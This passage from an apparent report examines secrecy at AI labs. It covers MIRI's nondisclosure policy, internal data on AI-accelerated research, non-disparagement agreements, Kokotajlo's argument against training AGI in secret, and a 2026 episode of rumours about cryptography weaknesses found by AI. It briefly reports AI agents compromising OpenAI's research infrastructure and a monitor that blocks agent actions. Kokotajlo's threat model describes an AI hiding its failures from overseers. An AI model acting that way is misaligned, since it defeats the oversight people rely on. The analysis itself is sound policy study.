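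A questioner asked which projects had succeeded, which had failed, what each had cost and why a donor should prefer the institute to other charities that also change course often. The employee named two successes (the earlier theoretical research and a recent book for the public) and one failure (the push of 2020 and 2021), but couldn't offer much to help outsiders judge future projects. None of the questions required a dangerous answer, but an organisation known for keeping dangerous secrets can leave ordinary questions unanswered for years before anyone asks whether danger is the reason.

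### Secrets between colleagues

Secrecy can also prevent people inside an organisation from examining each other's reasons. Taylor, who left the institute in 2017, before it announced the policy, published an account of her time there in 2021. She wrote that many researchers were working on secret projects she learned almost nothing about. Managers told staff not to ask one another about their work, because a colleague on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. She also said she was discouraged from writing a blog post about when AI would arrive, because a real discussion might make AI arrive sooner.

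This is one person's testimony about a painful period in her life, and former colleagues disagreed with her picture of the institute. Another defender of the disclosure policy said it existed to relieve researchers of the pressure to decide too early, in a field where nearly all the social rewards go to those who publish. By this account, if everyone on a project thought a result should obviously be public, it should be released without any bureaucracy. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Taylor was writing about an earlier period and the same rule can feel protective to one researcher and isolate another.

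If Taylor's account is right, only the executive could notice under this arrangement that two projects relied on the same mistaken assumption. Conjecture's later rules on secret projects carry a similar risk. Under such rules, a researcher who hears that colleagues have strong private reasons to expect AGI soon is in much the same position as the public, but may feel more obliged to believe them.

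### Can a closed group correct itself?

Supporters of closed research can reply that a group doesn't need the public to find its mistakes, because capable colleagues will criticise one another. There is some evidence for this. The institute's leaders concluded that their favoured research was going badly and changed direction without any outsider reading the work. The employee who answered questions in 2025 also said that staff estimates of a project's chance of success seem well calibrated, meaning that projects given a 20% chance succeed about a fifth of the time.

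The AI Futures Project provides evidence in both directions. Its staff discovered on their own that they had drawn one of their best-known graphs with the wrong formula, but only well after titotal had complained that the graph didn't come from their model. Hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* before publication, and the faulty speed-up calculation still got through. Many of them probably read the story and never opened the code, which is a common weakness of private review because people comment on what they are shown.

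The number of readers also matters. If each careful reader has a 5% chance of spotting a particular mistake, and they read independently, ten colleagues have a 40% chance of catching it and a hundred strangers have a 99% chance. Colleagues usually do worse than this because they tend to share the assumptions that led to the mistake. Strangers help only if they read the work. *AI 2027* had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, while the institute's open papers had attracted very few readers, so the institute lost less outside criticism by closing its research than the AI Futures Project would have lost by doing the same.

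The American fission physicists kept their secrets within a group that included much of their field, and could still check each other's measurements. A small institute with unusual ideas is in a weaker position, because few people are qualified to criticise those ideas and its secrecy policy excludes most of the people who are.

Most of the evidence that closed groups correct their own mistakes also comes from those groups. The institute's claim to be well calibrated may be true, but it rests on an employee's impression. The institute could test the claim by publishing the probability of success it gave each finished project and whether the project succeeded, without describing any of the research.

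## Does withholding widen the gap between AI labs and the public?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept a body of research secret that mostly failed. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also have successes to keep secret. Their staff use models that nobody outside has seen, so they learn first how those models score on tests, how much of the lab's research the models can do, and what goes wrong in training.

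People who see only the released models can misjudge how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models fit a simple pattern, in which abilities jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise improved at their old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) The pattern no longer fits when the company's unreleased models are included. Their scores come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team examined internal data for eleven weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025.

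Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that showing this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, access to that evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

### How far behind is the public?

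Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it.

METR's graph suggests a much shorter lag for some models. The forum user dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the graph's unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and took them to be other versions of the same underlying models. Their scores differed from the public ones by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the graph's trend of 29 points a year. But the graph also includes a stronger unreleased model with no public version, and outsiders can't tell how long the public will wait for one as strong.

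A delay of the same length also hides more progress as research speeds up. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, it now makes as much progress in 3 to 9 months as it once did in 6 to 17.

News of accidents also reaches the public after a delay. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities under the company's own risk rules. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described both events on 6 September, seven weeks after the first and a month after the second. Some of this information may have come out sooner, but the company decided when to release it.

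Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 that month. The public can't tell from these totals whether the blocked actions were mostly careless file deletions or something worse.

Secrecy doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, although far more capable systems already existed. Many people hadn't caught up with what the labs had already announced, so publishing more wouldn't have helped them much.

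### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

That sentence could reflect worry about a reckless race or a desire to protect the company's lead, because the "other AI developers" are also its competitors. Both motives may well be present. OpenAI promises to keep reporting its progress while protecting "security and proprietary information", so readers must also guess which of the two explains any particular omission.

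A company's refusal to publish a figure is harder to challenge when the company cites danger. If it says only that the figure is commercially sensitive, a journalist or legislator can answer that the public interest matters more than its profits. But someone who presses for a figure that the company calls dangerous may look reckless. According to Mowshowitz, the material that Anthropic removed included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Forecasters need that analysis more than almost anything else in the report, but a competitor might also find it useful.

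Other omissions are harder to defend on either ground. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

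The public wording was defensible, but it left out Anthropic's doubt. Disclosing that doubt could hardly have helped a rival train a model, and it mattered to everyone else. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

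### People who leave and people who hint

Former employees could tell the public some of what they know, but confidentiality agreements stop them from revealing facts. Non-disparagement agreements also stop them from criticising the company, even if they reveal nothing secret.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to say it existed, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left that spring, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then released most former staff from the promise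 not to criticise it. In July, Anthropic said it would not enforce similar clauses in some of its own severance agreements against people raising safety concerns.

Such agreements change what an outsider should infer from silence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab is hiding a serious problem. Suppose also that a former employee who is free to talk has a 50% chance of criticising the lab if the problem is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the former employee says nothing, the listener should lower the estimate to about 6%. If an agreement makes criticism ten times less likely in both cases, silence should lower the estimate only to about 9.6%. A listener who doesn't know about the agreement will still lower it to 6% and be falsely reassured. The ban on mentioning the agreement therefore damaged public understanding more than a ban on criticism alone would have.

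After OpenAI's retreat, former employees were free to give opinions, such as that the company was reckless. They still couldn't disclose confidential facts, so they often couldn't describe what had convinced them.

Current staff sometimes hint instead of explaining their reasoning. In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story on social media: "near the singularity; unclear which side." Later that month he told his followers that the hype was out of control, that OpenAI had not built AGI, and that they should cut their expectations a hundredfold. The first post gave readers nothing they could check, and it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong. A hint is evidence only if the person would be less likely to post it when nothing unusual is happening, which isn't true of staff who post because they enjoy the attention.

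Mowshowitz makes a fair argument against ignoring insiders' hints. People with inside information had been "shouting from the rooftops" that AI was accelerating, and METR's figures then supported their claim. He was surprised that so many readers hadn't expected this. But anyone who believed every hint would also have believed the hype that Altman had to play down.

### What the labs publish about automating research

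The three leading labs now publish figures on how much AI contributes to building AI, but each measures something different.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, came out on 18 November. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports the company's estimate that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*) but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users.

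Researchers choose what to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed over those months. The success rate would rise if the agents improved, but also if researchers learned to stop giving them tasks they couldn't do. According to OpenAI's September post, an AI classifier judged whether each task in an earlier set had succeeded, and the company excluded those with an uncertain outcome. If OpenAI used the same rule in November, the effect could be large. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 37 succeed, 43 fail and 20 are unclear. The reported rate is 37/80, or 46%, but the true rate could be anything from 37% to 57%.

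Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates how much of the whole research effort AI performs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated it on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). At level 4, Claude "leads", which means it does most of the task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Weighted by human working time, 26% of the work had reached level 4 in August, up from under 1% in February, and none had reached level 5.

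Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% therefore can't be compared. A lab could delegate only a tenth of its work to agents and still report that they complete 46% of that tenth.

The figures in Google DeepMind's model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon are less alarming than the usual forecasts. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with an extrapolation from METR's tests of how long a task AI can handle with 80% reliability. The extrapolated tasks were 41 times as long as those AI could handle inside Google and 33 times as long as those it could handle at OpenAI. However, task length doesn't show whether a lab's research as a whole is speeding up.

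Outsiders can test a released model, read how each lab defines its categories, and check whether the lab's figures are consistent, but they can't reread the sessions that OpenAI's classifier marked as successes or the Slack messages Anthropic drew its tasks from. Anthropic could help by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks and publishing how often their ratings match Claude's.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows why such details matter. In May, METR (2026) found that the report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. The report cited a staff survey on AI use, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. For an updated review, Anthropic gave METR the list of survey questions, which the public has not seen.

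In mathematics, by contrast, OpenAI released results from an internal model on 6 October, many with formal proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Its revision history, which The Rundown AI describes, records the changes, so readers can see which results failed and which still stand. If a similar error affected the 46% figure, only OpenAI could find it.

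### Have insiders made better forecasts?

Lab leaders' predictions with specific dates have a mixed record so far, though they should be more accurate than other people's if private knowledge gave the leaders a much clearer view of the future.

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that his own company had reached 80% by June 2026, nine months after the end of his range. He was right about the direction but much too early. In a post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, the author guessed that even at 90%, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate code of little value.

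OpenAI erred in the other direction, underestimating how soon its models would do serious mathematics even though it knew more about them than anyone else did. In November 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In May 2026 one of its models disproved a central conjecture in geometry that had stood for 80 years, as OpenAI's *Milestone* page records.

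OpenAI did better with its plan, announced in autumn 2025, to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September it said it had met this goal, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because OpenAI set the target, worked towards it and judged the result. Its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided the following month, so a stricter judge might have required more independence before calling the system an intern.

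Other insider predictions are too vague to score. The Decoder reported in 2026 that OpenAI's chief scientist had found AI progress surprisingly slow and promised big leaps ahead. The prediction, as reported, included no date or measurement that could be used to check it.

Among former staff, Kokotajlo has the best-known record. In 2021 he predicted the rise of chatbots, training runs costing a hundred million dollars and American limits on chip exports. But he made those forecasts before he joined OpenAI, so they show what a careful outsider could do with public information. *AI 2027*, which he and his colleagues published after he left, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Naam also compares its predictions with figures from inside the labs, and calculates that AI in the scenario completed tasks more than 100 times as long as those AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI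 or Google. Part of that difference arises because the scenario extrapolated from results on tidy test problems, and real research is messier.

Outsiders have made the opposite mistake. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. METR then estimated total progress at 1.9 times the old rate, and guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. On the simplest reading, AI's own contribution was a factor of

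1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

Greenblatt may still prove nearly right. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's 1.9 falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. With the same 80% share, AI would then have contributed a factor of 1.32. Other choices of method give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

Outsiders seem to have had a better theory than Anthropic of how staff productivity affects overall progress. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos, but estimated that doubling overall progress would require gains about ten times larger. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, took this to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast. It suggested that five times would be enough, but also questioned whether the reported gain was real. METR later estimated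 that progress had nearly doubled, which fits Redwood's view better but does not show how productive the staff had become.

Insiders therefore seem to know more about what is already happening in their labs than about when future advances will come. A listener can give real weight to an employee's claim that an unreleased model has done something new, but much less to the same employee's predicted date for AGI. Publishing internal data also lets outsiders make their own forecasts. After Anthropic released its 26% figure, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

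### Kokotajlo's case against building AGI in secret

Kokotajlo argued in his 2025 essay that the gap between labs and the public could itself become dangerous. He thought there was a good chance that a company would train AGI before 2030, and expected its leaders to hide this for months while they used the system to build even more powerful ones. They would keep it secret because they feared that the public would turn against them, competitors would race to catch up, and the government might shut them down.

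A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the system was safe. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo notes that some Manhattan Project physicists feared the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and their colleagues did calculations to check. He expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, with less calculation and more speculation.

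He distinguished failures that people can notice and repair from failures that the AI tries to keep them from noticing. Once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic. He thought the likeliest result of secrecy was an AI with the wrong goals that its overseers believed to be safe. If the overseers did get the goals right, a tiny group would control the most powerful technology in history, and even well-meaning people might be tempted to use it to protect themselves. He called secrecy unsafe because of the risk of wrong goals, and unethical largely because of the concentration of power.

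Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would start a race that the least careful developer would win. He changed his mind because he came to think the race was happening anyway. He still wouldn't publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He proposed that companies past a certain level of ability publish their best internal test scores and a written argument that their systems are safe. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use, and let employees criticise the safety argument in public without asking permission. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem.

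The security objection is that this plan would also help thieves and hostile governments. A public list of scores would show them whose models are worth stealing, and models in internal use may lack the filters that prevent misuse after release. A company also could not trust everyone on a list of 10,000 researchers. If each has a 99.9% chance of obeying the rules, the chance that all of them do is about one in 22,000. Monitoring would limit the harm that one rule-breaker could do but would not remove it.

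Kokotajlo, whose essay appears on the AI Futures Project's site, accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner. He thinks people exaggerate this drawback, because China's government will probably know what is happening anyway, just as Soviet spies knew about the Manhattan Project when most of Congress did not. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he says that security experts at major labs tell him they assume China has already got in. He doesn't name the experts, so readers have only his word for what they said. His essay also predicts that the labs will improve their security, which would weaken this part of his argument. The argument also doesn't apply to terrorists, who don't have a state's spies.

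The competitive objection is that if only one company published its results, it would inform its rivals and learn nothing in return. Kokotajlo replies that the rivals are already going about as fast as they can. That would have been wrong in 2020, when it took two years of other people's results to persuade Google's laboratories to build much larger models. His reply is more plausible today because every leading lab is spending heavily, but even a company going as fast as it can is able to change direction after learning what worked elsewhere. A rival would learn less from a published score than from a published method.

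One part of his forecast has so far been wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced that AI is accelerating their research, and OpenAI did so as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the industry to slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But they mostly withhold the evidence for this. OpenAI has also shown that a lab can disclose something useful without revealing a method. It reported that after it restricted its Astra models in August, the computing power it gave them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but other models used about 85% of what this freed. This showed outsiders that restricting the Astra models had barely reduced the total.

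In the same post, OpenAI said the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. Such a rule would largely answer the objection about competition, since every lab would have to reveal the same things. It would not address the security objection, and legislators would still have to decide which figures are safe to publish.

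## How have past warnings with hidden evidence turned out?

Most secret claims by AI labs and their staff are still impossible to judge because the evidence remains hidden. In three cases, outsiders have since learned enough to ask who was right and what harm the silence did. Two of them concern OpenAI, in 2019 and 2023. The third began in November 2026, when rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption protecting the internet. It is the best test so far because governments confirmed within days that part of the secret was real.

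### Two early cases at OpenAI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, but declined to release the full version because it worried that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. The company published a research paper, samples of the model's writing and a much smaller version. Readers could see why OpenAI was worried, but they couldn't test the full model.

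OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That alone doesn't show that the caution was needless, since it might have prevented misuse. But in August two graduate students had released their own copy of the full-sized model, made with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and no wave of fake news followed. Because of the delay, outside researchers had nine months to study how well people and software could detect machine-written text. OpenAI also lost some credibility, because many researchers saw the announcement as publicity.

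A 2023 warning from OpenAI researchers may never have reached the company's board. That November, as Sam Altman was returning to OpenAI after the board dismissed him, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources and had not seen the letter. Some staff connected the discovery with a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. The Verge then reported, also from an unnamed source, that the board had never received such a letter. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal concluded that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused it.

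Q* was a real project. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and that September the company released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Such models were far better at mathematics and programming, so if the researchers meant that Q* was important, they were right. Nobody has published their letter, so the public cannot tell whether they had a good argument that Q* threatened humanity. Rivals had similar models within months of o1's release, which suggests the secrecy had protected OpenAI's lead for a while.

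### What the rumours got right

Websites, banks and messaging apps rely on public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key or check each other's signatures. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, the best-known system, uses the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and has shorter keys. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved "post-quantum" replacements, mainly ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that large, and many systems still use the old algorithms.

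On 25 November 2026 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that AI labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography. He also predicted that some of the algorithms AI was finding would break systems now in use, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026). Two days later Aaronson clarified that he had specific information about one breakthrough, which would not bring "imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems" (quoted in America 2.0's online tracker of the rumours, *Has RSA encryption been broken?*, 2026). He said he had also heard countless rumours about other discoveries, some of which would be immediately dangerous if true.

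*AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), from the Chinese state news site 新华网, reports his two reasons for taking those other rumours seriously. Most earlier rumours about the labs' mathematical breakthroughs had proved correct, and he thought it would be a miracle if every existing system survived an attack by superhuman AI mathematicians. Readers could assess both reasons without secret information.

Aaronson had separated what he knew from what he had only heard, which is roughly what a careful speaker should do. Many of his readers ignored the distinction. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he compared himself to someone who hears meowing from a bag and is almost certain there is a cat inside, but who has also heard that the bag contains venomous snakes and live Ebola and doesn't know how much of that to believe. The *Financial Times* called his post "very annoying", and one critic demanded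 that his university fire him. Aaronson replied that he had only refused to lie when readers asked him directly.

Other people were less careful. Elon Musk said he had heard "from a few people" that an AI lab might have cracked RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA. Germany's cybersecurity agency then announced that it was "intensively reviewing" such claims, as Tangermann reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026). The announcement heightened people's fears, but it was hardly evidence either way, because the agency would look into a claim like that whether or not it was true. The people Musk heard from might also have heard the story from one another. Aaronson admitted that he couldn't trace the rumours he had heard back to their source.

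By 6 December, outsiders could compare five of the rumours with what had come out.

| Rumour | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A lab has a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography | True. Anthropic published it on 30 November |
| Labs have found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | True. US agencies confirmed it on 2 December |
| A lab has broken RSA-2048 | Nobody has shown a method or a broken key |
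| AI is close to settling P versus NP, a famous question about which problems computers can solve quickly | Nobody has published a proof |
| AI has proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve everything quantum ones can | OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, denied it |

On present evidence, most of the five warnings were wrong, but dismissing them all would have meant missing a real problem. The first warning was the only one Aaronson had vouched for based on specific information, and it was the first that a lab confirmed.

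The second rumour was harder for sceptics to dismiss. On 1 December, Recht (2026) called the talk of cracked encryption irresponsible in *Cryptopocalypse*, and argued that useful quantum computers don't exist and may never exist. That was a good reason not to worry about the attack Anthropic had just published, which needs a quantum computer. But it couldn't rule out a separate weakness that neither lab had announced, and the US government warned of one the next day.

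### The official warning

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies said that American "SI companies" (SI is the government's abbreviation for superintelligence) had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, and described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

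The statements are compatible, though the agencies did little to show how. The NSA's "significant threat" combined the new discoveries with the older worry about quantum computers. A weakness can also be serious long before anyone can use it. Cryptographers measure security in bits, and 128 bits means an attacker needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would take 11 trillion years. If a discovery reduced the security to 100 bits, the machine would still take 40,000 years, but at 80 bits it would take two weeks. The public doesn't know how large the real reduction is, or even whether the weakness is best described as a loss of bits.

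It was also unclear which discoveries the agencies meant. Anthropic had published its lattice papers, on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, only two days before. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the warning was connected to the papers, and noted that the NSA had not changed its advice on those standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the agencies' advice as following from the papers. The labs later said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the papers. Anyone who had linked the two before then might have come to distrust the algorithms that the NSA wanted them to adopt.

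Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the NSA's call that day. Two of them had made the discoveries, so their backing was not independent confirmation. Others had reasons to want a faster switch anyway, and Google already had a 2029 target for its own. The companies' support was good evidence that switching was sensible, but much weaker evidence about the hidden flaw.

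Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, spoke more directly about the flaw. He told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was "new" and "valid", though not an immediate threat, according to Ana Maria Constantin's article *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). The centre also said that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use, different from the ones in Anthropic's papers. The NSA had briefed the centre, so the two agencies' opinions may not be independent. Still, Whitehouse vouched for the discovery itself, whereas the statement that companies signed only supported better encryption.

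On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also named no affected algorithm, and reports the next day did not name one either.

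Two separate discoveries are stronger evidence than one, but the companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If they had, other labs could probably find it too, and secrecy would protect people for a shorter time. The companies seemed to have this in mind when they said "American labs are not the only research labs."

It is easy to see why they kept the methods secret, but withholding the dates is harder to justify. An adversary might learn from the dates how capable a model has to be to find such a flaw. Without them, though, outsiders can't check whether the labs reported the flaw promptly, or how long the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, knew about it before warning the public.

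### What the official advice gave away

The agencies never said which algorithms were weak, but the NSA had to tell operators what to do, and its instructions contained clues. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, worked through them within hours of their release. He started with the list of things operators should look for, which included elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two of the larger ones (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). That covered P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, although the NSA didn't name it. The list also included two other kinds of cryptography that mostly use curves of about that size, but it didn't include RSA.

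Valsorda then looked at what the NSA would let people keep using. Operators were to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA if they could. Systems that couldn't switch yet could use P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA until then, and some old ones could even use 2,048-bit RSA. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA and P-384 might be fine for now.

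The list had a more innocent explanation. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. The algorithms on the list were already unapproved for national security systems, as Matishak and Martin also note. If the NSA would have printed the same list anyway, readers should learn nothing from it.

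The advice on what to keep is better evidence. The NSA was advising the operators of America's own secret networks, and it would have been reckless to suggest RSA as a stopgap if it knew that somebody could easily break it. This also counts against the rumour about RSA-2048. The NSA had changed its old policy in one respect, by accepting hybrid key exchange, which runs an elliptic curve and ML-KEM together, after previously recommending against it. Valsorda took the change as a sign of haste, since one hybrid was already the most widely available way to switch. The NSA would have had no reason to make that change if it were merely repeating its old advice.

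These clues make 256-bit curves the most likely answer but don't prove it. Neither the labs nor the agencies have confirmed Valsorda's reading. Others got a different impression from Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who warned about "anything that uses RSA", according to Constantin's *Prince* (2026). int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a blog post that agreed with Valsorda, asked how badly P-256 had suffered and answered "No idea", because no public paper explained the problem.

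On 3 December Google and Mozilla, which make the Chrome and Firefox browsers, announced that they were moving away from P-256, so anyone following the browsers could now see which algorithm their makers wanted to drop. Google had backed the official warning, so it may have known more than Valsorda did, or its engineers may have reasoned as he had.

Other information had leaked earlier. An observer noticed that the timetable for a closed cryptography meeting at MIT on 17 November had listed a session on interpreting Anthropic's results, which the organisers later renamed "discussion". On 29 November a cryptographer whom Anthropic had briefed published the title of Anthropic's paper in scrambled form, and somebody had worked it out by the next morning. On 30 November *The Information* reported that Chen had told OpenAI's researchers to stop using AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography,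 because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The report also named the types of problem he was worried about.

The agencies could hardly have prevented Valsorda's inference without making their advice useless. Protecting people from a weak algorithm requires telling them to stop using it, and attackers can read the same advice. This creates an attention hazard, though probably a modest one here, since P-256 was already one of the most attractive targets in the world. Attackers learned more from the confirmation that a weakness existed than from having their attention drawn to P-256.

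### What the secrecy cost and saved

Bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December. Its owners authorise payments with signatures that depend on elliptic curves, and the labs did not say whether those were affected. On 5 December, after the joint statement, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Meanwhile, shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

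Only part of the fall can be blamed on secrecy. If Valsorda is right, bitcoin owners had reason to worry, and they might have sold even faster if the labs had named the algorithm. The avoidable losses fell on people who sold safe assets because nobody would tell them which ones were safe.

The contradictory messages did more obvious harm. According to Garrett, readers variously took the NSA's advice to mean that all cryptography was broken, that everything was fine, or that it depended. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was. By 5 December a US official was reassuring the public that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not need to hoard food.

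Some of the false information could also have led people to make their systems less safe. An administrator who believed in late November that AI had broken RSA might reasonably have switched to P-256, the standard modern alternative. That would have replaced an algorithm the NSA would tolerate with one that Valsorda thinks is weak. There is no evidence that many people did this, and most organisations can't change anything in a few days. The risk would have been larger if the silence had lasted for months.

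Anthropic could have ended some of the confusion sooner. Aaronson didn't understand why the company hadn't released its lattice paper once the rumours started, since it posed no imminent threat. Xinhuanet wondered whether the labs would have disclosed their results promptly if Aaronson and others had not talked. Anthropic had first shown the paper to outside cryptographers and the government, which takes time. But while the company stayed silent about a fairly harmless result, people could imagine something much worse.

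Nobody has published a working attack, but defenders have started to act. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Switching early is expensive and disruptive, so it is better evidence that they believe their warning than anything in their statement. The browser makers responded within a day of the NSA's advice. Experts who saw no sign that AI had cracked modern encryption still urged businesses to hurry, as Geller reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026).

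The absence of a published attack is only weak evidence that secrecy worked. Four days after the warning is very early, and a spy agency that had found the same flaw would keep quiet about it. Secrecy also can't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, and every month of delay gives them more of it.

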